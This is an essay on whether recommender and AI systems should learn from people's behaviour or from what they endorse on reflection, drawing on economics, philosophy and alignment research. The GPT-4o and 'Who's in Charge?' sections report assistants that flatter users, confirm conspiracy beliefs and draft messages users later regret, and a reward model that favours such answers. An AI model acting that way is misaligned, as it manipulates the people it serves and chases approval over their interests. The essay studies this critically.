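Their model splits a person into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit the platform. During the visit, an impulsive self reacts to each video first. If the video makes the impulsive self want another, the person watches another, even if the reflective self wants to stop.

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still getting something out of the videos. After each one it wants another with probability *q*, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) videos on average. Each video is worth *v* on average, minus *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. In the second phase, the reflective self has had enough but can't leave until a video fails to hook the impulsive self. Each video hooks it with probability *p*, so this phase adds *p*/(1 − *p*) videos on average. They are worth nothing to the reflective self, and each still costs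 *W*. Adding the two phases gives

average videos per visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*),

average net value of a visit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net value would be negative, the reflective self stays away. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1:

| What the platform offers | *p* | *q* | Videos per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No temptation | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Some temptation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
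| More temptation | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |
| Even more | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
| Too much | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 (the person stays away) | 0 |
| No temptation, longer-lasting interest | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

If a platform made its videos steadily more tempting, visits would double in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when only temptation changes, the longest visits are worth nothing. In the last row, visits also double in length, but their value doubles too. A platform that looks only at session length can't tell which of these is happening.

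Viewing and net value rise and fall together when *p* is zero and *v* stays the same, because net value is then the number of videos multiplied by *v* − *W*. But if the platform raised *q* to 0.9 and *v* fell to 1.2, people would watch ten videos instead of five and get a net value of 2 instead of 5, even without an impulsive self.

Temptation isn't always bad either. Suppose tempting videos are also more enjoyable, so that *v* is 2 + 0.8*p*. The net value of a visit then rises from 5 to 6 as *p* goes from 0 to 0.5. After that it falls, reaching zero when *p* is about 0.9, which is also where visits are longest, at almost 14 videos.

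The platform in this model has no interest in profit. It wants to make its users happy, and it goes wrong only because it assumes that longer visits mean happier users. It could learn more by watching whether people come back, since the reflective self makes that decision. But someone who gets a value of 1 from each visit comes back just like someone who gets 5. (The model also counts only the reflective self's view of the visit, which not everyone would accept.)

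### Time people would rather not have spent

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to measure how much less people would use their phones if they had more self-control. In 2020, they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and installed an app that recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

A random group of participants received a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Changes took effect only the next day, and in most cases people couldn't override a limit once they reached it. Although nobody paid them to use the tool, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants would give up an average of $4.20 to have the tool for three weeks, which suggests they had been using their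 phones more than they wanted.

Separately, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments ended and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests some of the earlier use had been habit. Allcott and colleagues used an economic model to combine the two results and estimated that self-control problems accounted for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31%.

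The 31% relies on the model's assumptions, such as how quickly habits fade, but the 16% comes directly from the experiment. The surveys guided people in setting limits that matched their ideal use, so the tool alone would probably have had a smaller effect. The participants were volunteers, and the pandemic had just begun. Short videos have since become much more popular, so the share could be quite different now.

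An average also hides large differences between people. *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy brief by the same economists, reports that about 42% of participants didn't want to change how much they used their phones, while about 40% wanted to cut their use by more than a fifth. In their model, self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of people and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A platform that applied one discount to everyone's viewing time would be wrong about most of its users.

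People can overuse these apps and still be better off with them. The brief puts the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. It also cites estimates that a single platform gives Americans between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year, after subtracting what they pay. This resembles the middle rows of the table, where visits are too long but still worth making.

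### What people say about the posts they get

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues used Twitter's ranking in early 2023 to compare engagement with what users said they wanted. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

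Users rated the tweets that the ranking chose only 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary) higher than the recent ones. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform, so the extra time came with almost no gain in how much people said they wanted the tweets. The ranking also selected angrier tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political ones) and more tweets hostile to the reader's political opponents.

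The researchers then built a third timeline from the ten tweets each user had rated best. It had less anger and hostility than the engagement timeline, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. People seem to have endorsed some of the hostility, at least when surveyed. But the third timeline drew on only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so there may have been few friendly tweets from the other side to choose from.

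The recent tweets aren't a perfectly neutral comparison, because rankings influence whom people follow. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which users of X (formerly Twitter) spent seven weeks with either a ranked or a chronological feed. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative, but switching away from it had no comparable effect. One reason seems to be that people kept following conservative activists they had started following while using the ranked feed. A log of whom they follow would therefore partly record what the ranking had shown them.

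### Quick choices and careful ones

If impulsiveness is the problem, counts of quick choices should mislead more than counts of careful ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by measuring how much people favored their own social group. In one experiment, 981 people chose four films from a list of recommendations. The researchers randomly assigned each recommendation a name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. Some participants had 15 minutes and a slow clock, and the rest had 5 minutes and a clock that counted milliseconds. Participants with 15 minutes were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, compared with 3.1 points for those with 5 minutes.

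In a second experiment, with 753 white men, the researchers found no significant favoritism at either speed. Even so, a ranking algorithm trained on the hurried choices placed films from the participant's own group 3.3 places higher, compared with 1.9 places for one trained on the unhurried choices. They argue that averaging over many choices reveals a bias too small to see in individual ones. But an algorithm applies whatever pattern it finds to every film, so a chance difference in the training data could also produce a consistent gap.

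Agan and colleagues then studied two parts of Facebook. In a survey, people said they put less thought into reacting to posts in the News Feed than into adding friends from the "People You May Know" list. Next, 662 American users rated each post near the top of their feed by how much they wanted to see it. Among posts that users rated equally, those by friends of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher. The researchers detected no such gap in the "People You May Know" list, which they checked for 436 users. They found the same pattern among 200 users in India, where they compared Hindus and Muslims.

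For some of the American users, the researchers also recorded recent reactions and comments. Posts by friends of the user's own race made up 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the last ten they had interacted with. People can react only to posts they see, so the 59.9% partly reflects Facebook's ranking.

The Facebook results fit the idea that quick choices mislead more, but they don't show that speed is the cause, because the researchers also asked a different question about each part of Facebook. Users rated how much they wanted to see a post, but how familiar they were with a suggested friend. The results also contrast with the Twitter audit, where following stated preferences left users with fewer tweets from the other political side. Favoring one's own side in politics may be more deliberate than favoring one's own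 race.

### What happens without engagement ranking

Engagement data must give platforms useful information, because people use platforms less without it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects evidence from public sources and a workshop with people from seven platforms. When researchers gave some users mostly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer tweets a day.

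Several platforms reported that people with chronological feeds were also less likely to keep coming back, and that this lasted for months or years. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to return, so this is better evidence than the drop in viewing that people valued the ranked feed. The drop in viewing could just mean less compulsive viewing. The evidence from return rates isn't conclusive either, because people also return out of habit.

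Chronological feeds were also worse in some ways that most users would probably care about. The share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. However, the rankings they replaced used measures of quality as well as predicted engagement, so engagement data alone doesn't explain the difference.

A change can affect users' behavior differently in the long term than in the short term. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos it considered trashy, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was rising. A company that ran either test for only a few weeks would have drawn the wrong conclusion, even about engagement.

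Serving users better also doesn't always reduce the time they spend on a platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested several ways of reordering feeds for social benefit. Overall, these changes reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased it on X.

### Thumbs up for flattery

Companies that run AI assistants collect similar data, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after the release was complete. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

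The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favor agreeable answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so it isn't clear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

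Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but nobody had built a test for flattery. OpenAI released the model because the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

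### Approval now, regret later

Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have since compared immediate ratings with signs of later harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that might lead people to hold false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. In some cases, the assistant confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy or wrote a user's romantic messages word for word. A language model classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations.

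The researchers also classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three types of risk. The share was also above average where there were signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs, but well below average where there were signs that they had acted against their values or taken on judgments that weren't their own. Some users in this last group had sent messages the assistant wrote and then told it things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition".

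The low ratings in that last group partly result from how the researchers selected the cases. They often looked for users expressing regret, and someone who has just complained about a message is unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The ratings also cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Users may sometimes want to defer to the assistant, and might still want to after thinking about it.

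Waiting for regret wouldn't catch every harm either. Most of the people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs kept believing them, and some ended relationships or lost money. If the researchers had asked them a month later whether the conversation had helped, many would probably have said yes. They would have had plenty of time to reflect but not adequate information, so their answer still wouldn't be an endorsement.

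Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke this kind of behavior in an assistant, generated 32 answers to each, and checked which answers the model scored highest. The reward model's training was meant to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers, but it sometimes scored the risky ones higher. Because the researchers picked the prompts most likely to provoke the behavior, the test doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

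### Can users teach the system what they want?

A user who knows that a system learns from her behavior could change that behavior to teach the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyzes how hard this would be. In its model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with what the system offers, her impulsive self decides for how long, and the system tries to maximize total engagement.

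Suppose a therapy chatbot can either affirm whatever a user says or help her make progress. Affirming conversations last 50 minutes and useful ones last 20. If she accepts both kinds whenever they are offered, a chatbot that maximizes her time will offer only affirmation. For it to offer useful conversations instead, she has to accept fewer than 40% of the affirming ones while still accepting every useful one, because 40% of 50 minutes is 20 minutes. Each time she refuses, she gives up any comfort the conversation would have brought, and she benefits only later, once the chatbot has learned what kind of user she is. This is harder when other users really do want affirmation, because at first her behavior looks the same as theirs.

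Shirali proved that each type of user has a critical horizon. Users who look further ahead than this can steer the system toward what they want. The rest lose more by refusing than they gain, so they end up doing what suits the system. The result is purely theoretical, and it assumes that the system already knows how each type of user behaves. It also makes logs harder to interpret, because a user who is trying to steer the system will turn down things she would have enjoyed, so her refusals can't be read as simple dislikes.

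A small extra effort that the system can observe, such as clicking a button to show disinterest, greatly shortens the horizon because the user can send a clear signal without giving up the conversation. Many platforms already have such buttons, but Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use them.

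## When conduct and endorsement differ, which should count?

The man who orders pizza at work every day wishes on Sundays that he ate salad. What a machine should order for him depends on whether his orders or his wishes should count, and a designer can't determine that by collecting more data about his lunches. Economists and philosophers were arguing about such cases long before recommender systems existed.

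### The argument from conduct

The argument for going by what people do has three premises:

1. People choose what they prefer.
2. Their mistakes even out when they choose many times.
3. A machine should give people what they prefer.

If all three are true, a machine should give people what they choose most often. Following this argument keeps designers from replacing other people's tastes with their own, and its conclusion is often right. As Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) say in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, when a ten-year-old chooses chocolate ice cream over vanilla, ice cream parlors should cater to her taste.

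### Do people choose what they prefer?

In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility and preferences from economics, because nobody could observe them. His project grew into revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, separates three things that now share the name: mathematical tools for deriving utility functions from choices, the claim that choices are the only evidence economists should use, and the claim that a preference is only a pattern of choices.

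If a preference is just a pattern of choices, people choose what they prefer by definition. Sen (1977) objected in *Rational Fools* that under this definition, anyone who chooses consistently appears to maximize their own utility, even a "raving altruist". The definition also takes away the reason for following people's choices. If "she prefers pizza" only means that she chooses it, we can't justify a machine giving her what she chooses by saying that she prefers it.

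Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends a richer meaning of "preference", in which preferring pizza to salad means ranking it higher after considering everything one thinks relevant. On this view, choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck repeats the philosopher Johanna Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. Anyone who inferred that Sam likes wasabi would probably predict his next meal badly. People also have preferences about things they can't choose. A player in a game cares which move the opponent makes, and a voter can prefer that one party control the Senate even when she knows the outcome won't affect her own interests.

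Defenders of the strict theory point out that choices are most of the data economists have, so an inference that doesn't go beyond choices is safer. Beck replies that this safety is of little use if we want to explain or predict what people do. "She chose the vegetarian dish because she prefers it" explains nothing if preferring it is the same as choosing it.

Sen (1973) argued in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* that revealed preference theory presumes too little, because there are sources of information about people's preferences besides their choices, and too much, because a choice may be a compromise between the person's own welfare and other considerations. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* discusses his example of a dinner guest who would take an apple from a full bowl but leaves the last one for somebody else. These choices look inconsistent only if we ignore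 manners. Hédoin (2016) argues in *Sen’s criticism of revealed preference theory and its ‘neo-samuelsonian critique’* that current versions of the theory escape part of this critique, but that the critique still applies outside consumer choice and markets.

These objections show that we can't infer preferences from choices without knowing what the person believed and which options were open. If we know both, choices are still evidence of preferences.

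### Do mistakes even out?

Random mistakes even out over repeated choices. If a woman presses the wrong button on the lunch form one day in twenty, a year of orders will still show what she likes. People can also learn from repetition, as Beshears and colleagues point out. For example, people who rent videos learn to return them on time after paying a late fee.

But many mistakes aren't random, and many choices bring no useful feedback. Beshears and colleagues list five warning signs that choices may not match a person's real interests: the person accepted a default, the choice was complicated, the person had little experience with it, someone was marketing an option, or the benefits and drawbacks came at different times. Their main examples concern saving for retirement. At four companies, 25% to 43% of new employees were in the savings plan after six months if they had to sign up, compared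 with 86% to 96% if the company enrolled them automatically. A worker can contribute to the wrong fund every month for thirty years without learning that it was wrong. After Enron and two other companies collapsed and their employees lost much of their savings, workers elsewhere did little to reduce their holdings of their own employers' stock.

Beshears and colleagues also work through a case in which repetition makes the evidence worse. Suppose a trip to the gym costs a woman 4 units of effort today and brings her 6 units of benefit tomorrow. She gives anything that isn't immediate half its weight. When she plans a trip for next week, both amounts are in the future, so its value is

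−½ · 4 + ½ · 6 = +1,

and she decides to go. When the day comes, the effort is immediate and the value is

−4 + ½ · 6 = −1,

so she stays home. If this happens a hundred times, the log shows a hundred refusals, and a learner will become very sure that she doesn't want to go to the gym. Yet if someone had asked her a week ahead, she would have said yes every time.

The arithmetic doesn't show that her plans are right and her refusals wrong. Beshears and colleagues say revealed preferences can't be a reliable guide in such a case, and that we need a further assumption about which of her judgments to respect.

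### From desired to desirable

The claim that a machine should give people what they prefer needs its own defense. John Stuart Mill famously attempted something similar in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He argued that the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and that likewise the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it.

The standard reply comes from G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Desirable" means worth desiring, not able to be desired in the way that "visible" means able to be seen. People can desire things that are bad for them, so their desiring something doesn't show that they ought to desire it.

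Mill's defenders answer that he was offering evidence, not a strict proof. If most people who know a thing well want it, that is some reason to think it is good. Mill also didn't treat all desires as equally good evidence. To decide which of two pleasures was better, he relied on people who had experienced both. By that test, the opinions of staff who have never tried the salad shouldn't count for much.

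Hausman takes a similar view of preferences. In his account, satisfying people's preferences usually makes them better off, because people tend to prefer what they think is good for them and are often right. But a preference can rest on a false belief, and someone can knowingly prefer something that makes her worse off, such as giving her savings to a stranger. Preferences are therefore evidence about well-being, but satisfying them isn't the same thing as well-being. A machine meant to promote well-being would stop following a person's preferences when there was good reason to think they were misleading.

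### Three accounts of endorsement

Someone who rejects the argument from conduct still has to explain why one of a person's wishes has more authority than another. The best-known answer comes from Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires about their desires. In an example from a lecture handout on MIT OpenCourseWare, a person wants to want to concentrate on her work. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

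Frankfurt illustrated it with drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to take it, and he wants the second desire to win. When he takes the drug anyway, he acts on a desire that he doesn't regard as his own will. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. A third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which desire wins. All three could take the same doses, so you couldn't necessarily tell them apart from a record of their drug use.

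Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that a desire about desires is still only a desire, so it isn't clear why it should represent the whole person. He distinguished between wanting and valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any good in it. Watson took a person's own view to be what they judge worth doing. He later conceded that people sometimes do something wholeheartedly because it is fun, without thinking it is the best thing to do.

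In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis proposed that to value something is to desire to desire it, and that a thing is good if we would value it under ideal conditions. The main condition is that we imagine the thing as fully and vividly as possible.

The three accounts can disagree about the man with the pizza:

| Account | What the designer needs to know | When his pizza orders go against what he endorses |
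|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Which desire he wants to act on | He wants his wish for salad to win at noon |
| Watson | Which lunch he judges better | He thinks salad is the better lunch, all things considered |
| Lewis | What he would want to want after fully imagining both | He would still want to want salad after imagining years of each |

If he thinks pizza is worth the health risk but would like to be the kind of person who craves salad, he may endorse salad on Frankfurt's account but pizza on Watson's. The man's Sunday wish isn't enough on Lewis's account, because he may never have imagined giving up pizza in detail. That requirement makes Lewis's test the most demanding and the hardest to carry out, since nobody can fully imagine two futures and a machine would have to estimate the result.

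Economists could represent such conflicts too, though not with a single preference order. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) describes Sen's proposal that people rank their own rankings. The man might rank lunches one way by appetite and another by health, then rank the health ranking above the appetite one.

Frequent behavior can still count under all of these accounts. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon raises the possibility that a desire is truly ours because of its role in our lives, whether or not we freely adopted it. A man who calls his sister every evening may never have thought about why, but it would be odd to say the calls aren't really his.

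### The case against endorsement

Approving of something takes less effort than doing it. *Nudging to donate organs* reports a finding that most consumers say they would stop buying a brand if its maker used child labor, but significantly fewer do. In *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005), Murphy, Allen and colleagues compared what people said they would pay for things with what people paid when the money was real. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the median ratio of stated to actual payment was 1.35, so someone who would really pay $20 might say $27. The ratio was far higher in some comparisons.

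A uniform exaggeration of 35% would do little harm, because it would leave the order of people's priorities unchanged. It would be worse if people exaggerated more about things that sound admirable. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that people exaggerate more about public goods, such as protecting the environment, than about private ones.

But saying "I would pay $27" is a prediction about one's own spending, and a person can predict badly while being sincere about what is worth supporting. Ordering pizza doesn't show that a man is lying when he says he wishes he ate salad. Still, if he never gives up anything for salad, even when it would be easy, it is harder to believe he has thought about what he would lose. Stated approval is better evidence when the person has experienced both options and has had to give something up for the one he approves of.

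A different problem arises when other people decide what someone really wants. In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), Newman, Bloom and Knobe found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behavior they considered morally good. Observers judged this by their own values, so those with different values saw different true selves in the same person. The effect didn't depend on whether the behavior came from the person's beliefs or feelings. Observers therefore seem to have sided with whichever part of the person they agreed with, rather than consistently favoring reflection or impulse.

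This means that a designer who claims to serve users' "real" wishes may be serving his own. For example, one who thinks people eat too much pizza will easily believe that, deep down, they agree. The result doesn't show that people are wrong about what they themselves endorse, because the participants were judging others.

### Is there a rational self to consult?

Many economists respond to irrational choices by trying to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned without error, which Hausman calls preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to think such an agent exists.

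They ask us to imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then give him unlimited intelligence, memory, information and self-control, but leave his feelings alone. This improved Joe would know exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not settle which is better overall. If they don't, he can still take whichever is in front without making a mistake, and he has no hidden preference for fruit or cake that the cafeteria could discover.

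Real experiments raise the same difficulty. Students who were given a coffee mug and asked what they would sell it for typically valued it at $7.12, while students who could choose between the mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. It is hard to see a good reason for the difference, but that doesn't tell us which figure is too high or too low. Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easier, such as when two energy suppliers sell exactly the same product and we can safely call it a mistake to choose the more expensive one.

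Hausman replied that we can often tell what someone would prefer without assuming an inner agent. Suppose a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges harm it, and regrets every binge. Given these ordinary facts about her, it seems reasonable to say that she would avoid binges if she were fully rational. But consistency alone doesn't tell us which of her attitudes should change, since she could also become consistent by caring less about her health. Her regret points toward giving up sugar, but other people's regrets may be less clear. In their reply, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante and colleagues acknowledge that Hausman doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticize.

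The objection is strong against anyone who claims that every person has a complete set of true preferences. *Debiasing or regularisation?* considers another reading of "true preference", on which economists are tidying data to fit their model rather than removing errors. Endorsement, in the sense of approval on reflection, requires much less than a complete ranking. Joe can have no settled preference between cake and fruit and still be certain that he doesn't want the cafeteria to lie to him about the ingredients. When reflection gives a person no answer, their choices don't conflict with anything they endorse.

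The objection also weakens the argument from conduct. If Joe has no preference between cake and fruit apart from their position on the counter, then even a thousand purchases of cake show only where the cake was placed.

### Huckleberry Finn's conscience

*The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, discusses a case in which, unlike the earlier cases, impulse looks wiser than reflection. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is helping Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed his town's morality, so he believes he is helping to steal Jim from his owner, and he sets off to turn Jim in. When two men looking for runaways ask whether his companion is white or black, Huck can't give Jim up and says his companion is white. Afterward he feels guilty and blames himself for being weak.

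On Frankfurt's account, Huck seems to resemble the unwilling addict. He wants both to protect Jim and to do his duty, and he wishes he had acted on the second desire. Watson's account also seems to count in favor of turning Jim in, because Huck judges that to be right. A machine that helped Huck live up to the principle he endorsed would have helped send Jim back to slavery.

One reply is that Huck hasn't fully endorsed his principle, because full endorsement requires adequate information and he has never heard a good argument against slavery. Lewis's test may also give a better answer, because Huck might stop wanting to want Jim's capture if he vividly imagined Jim's life as a slave. But Huck already knows Jim well and isn't missing any obvious fact. His error is moral, and if "adequate information" includes the correct moral view, we can no longer find out what people endorse by asking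 them.

Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that Huck Finn deserves credit for what he does because he is responding to Jim as a fellow human being, even though he couldn't put this into words. If so, a person's conduct can reflect moral knowledge that is missing from his stated principles. When someone keeps failing to do what he says he should, the failure may be a reason to doubt the principle.

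But the case doesn't support following the most common behavior. Huck's act was rare, and most people in his town would presumably have turned Jim in and approved of doing so. Counting what they did would therefore have led to the same conclusion as asking what they approved of. Huck was right because he noticed something about Jim, and a count alone couldn't show that.

### What should a machine aim at?

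Researchers in AI alignment disagree about the same question. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what they are, and treat human behavior as the ultimate source of information about them. By preferences, he means how people would rank whole futures, and he counts what people say as behavior, as well as what they do. His proposal differs from the argument from conduct because he doesn't assume that people choose what they prefer. For example, the Go champion Lee Sedol played losing moves against the program AlphaGo, but he didn't want to lose.

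Russell's machine could therefore learn that the man with the pizza wants to eat salad. It would need some assumption about how his preferences lead to his orders and complaints, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behavior alone can't supply one. If he really has different preferences at noon and on Sunday, the machine would still have to choose between them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences are the wrong target. A ranking of salad over pizza doesn't show whether the person cares about health, animals or money, and some values may not be comparable on one scale. Rational choice theory also provides no way to judge which preferences are acceptable. They propose that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate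 and agree on those standards.

This changes the meaning of the ratings that developers collect. As *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) explains the argument, a rater who picks one of two answers is judging which is the better example of its kind in that context, not reporting what the eventual user wants. A standard for good assistants could also rule out flattery that users give a thumbs-up.

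Role standards only partly avoid the problem, because a group that agrees on a standard is endorsing it. Huck's town could have agreed on a standard for helpful assistants that included reporting runaways. The requirement that everyone affected take part would prevent this, since Jim would have to agree too. The standard therefore depends largely on who takes part and how much power they have.

### Judging by the later view

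The proposals so far barely cover machines that change what people want. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from the claim that such changes are unavoidable. They draw on work by Carroll and colleagues showing that existing methods each already favor a person's preferences from a different time. Inverse reinforcement learning favors the preferences people showed early on, in their demonstrations. Recommender systems favor what people want at the moment, and reinforcement learning from human feedback favors how they judge the result afterward.

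Kanwal and Tran suggest judging a whole course of events, τ, from the person's preferences at the end of it, θ_T. A system may act only in ways that satisfy

*D*(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where *D* measures how dissatisfied the person is when looking back, and ε is the most dissatisfaction the designers allow. *D* is high if the person would have preferred some change to the past that was readily available. If the man looks back at 70 and wishes that someone had taken pizza off the menu, the machine that kept ordering it has failed him.

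But a system can make *D* small either by giving the man a life he will approve of or by changing him until he approves of the life he got. A video platform could pass the test by making its users so fond of short clips that they no longer missed reading books.

To prevent this, Kanwal and Tran also limit how far a system may shift people's preferences. At each time *t*, they measure the distance Δ(*t*) between the preferences they expect a person to have with the system and those they expect under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. This distance must never exceed a maximum, δ, and its sum over time must not exceed a budget, *B*.

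For example, suppose a user's taste for short clips would otherwise stay at 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a platform raises it by 0.02 a week. After ten weeks the gap is 0.20, and the weekly gaps add up to 0.02 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 1.10. If δ is 0.25 and *B* is 1, the platform stays within the first limit but breaks the second in week ten. Kanwal and Tran describe the first limit as a cap on the speed of change, but their definition caps the size of the gap, so the platform could raise the user's taste by 0.20 in a single week without breaking it.

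The limits also apply to good influences. A teacher who gives a student a lasting love of books in one week may use up the budget faster than the platform does. Kanwal and Tran respond by choosing a baseline that suits the setting. A tutoring system, for example, might be compared with a human tutor. They also require that a system not increase people's factual errors. That requirement would count against an assistant that confirmed a conspiracy theory, even if the user was still grateful years later.

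Carroll and colleagues considered a stricter rule, which would let a system act only if the result was at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person might come to have. Doing nothing always passes this test, and Kanwal and Tran expect that a system following the rule would often do nothing.

Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that comparison with no intervention works badly when a person's existing path involves addiction or discrimination. Huck was on such a path. A friend who persuaded him that slavery was wrong would have made his values very different from the ones his town would have given him, and a strict limit on influence would have forbidden that persuasion.

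## How can a learner be made to tell the two apart?

A designer who decides that endorsement should count still has to find out what people endorse, and counts alone can't show that. Removing duplicates and giving near copies less weight only correct for records that don't reflect new choices. To interpret the remaining choices, a learner needs more information, such as what people saw before they chose, how their choices change with circumstances, or what they think of the result.

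### Correcting for exposure

Suppose a news site shows one article to each of 1,000 visitors, picking at random. It shows article X to 900 of them, and 270 click on it. It shows article Y to the other 100, and 50 click. X gets more clicks in total, even though visitors who were shown Y were more likely to click (50% versus 30%).

To make this correction, inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the probability that the visitor saw the article. Each click on X counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, for a total of 300. Each click on Y counts as 1/0.1, or 10, for a total of 500. The totals estimate how many clicks each article would have received if the site had shown it to all 1,000 visitors.

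This makes the estimate for Y less precise. Chance would typically move Y's total by about 50 and X's by about 15. If the site had shown Y only ten times and gotten five clicks, Y would still score 500, but chance would typically move that score by about 160.

Propensities are harder to work out for search results, because people don't look at everything on the page. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, assumed that the chance of someone looking at a result depends only on its position. For a week, they had a search engine for scientific articles swap its top result with one from a random position in the first 21. They compared how often people clicked on the same result in each place, and estimated that the least noticed positions got about 12% as much attention as the top one. They used these propensities to weight 21 days of ordinary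 clicks, and trained a ranking on the weighted clicks. In a live test against a ranking trained on unweighted clicks, their ranking won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

In simulations, more clicks brought the weighted learner close to one trained on expert judgments, but barely improved the unweighted one. With few clicks, the unweighted learner did better. Setting small propensities too high did limited harm, but setting them too low could do a lot. If the news site estimated Y's propensity at 0.2, Y's total would be 250, which is too low but closer to the truth than the raw count of 50. If it estimated the propensity at 0.05, the total would be 1,000, as if every visitor would click.

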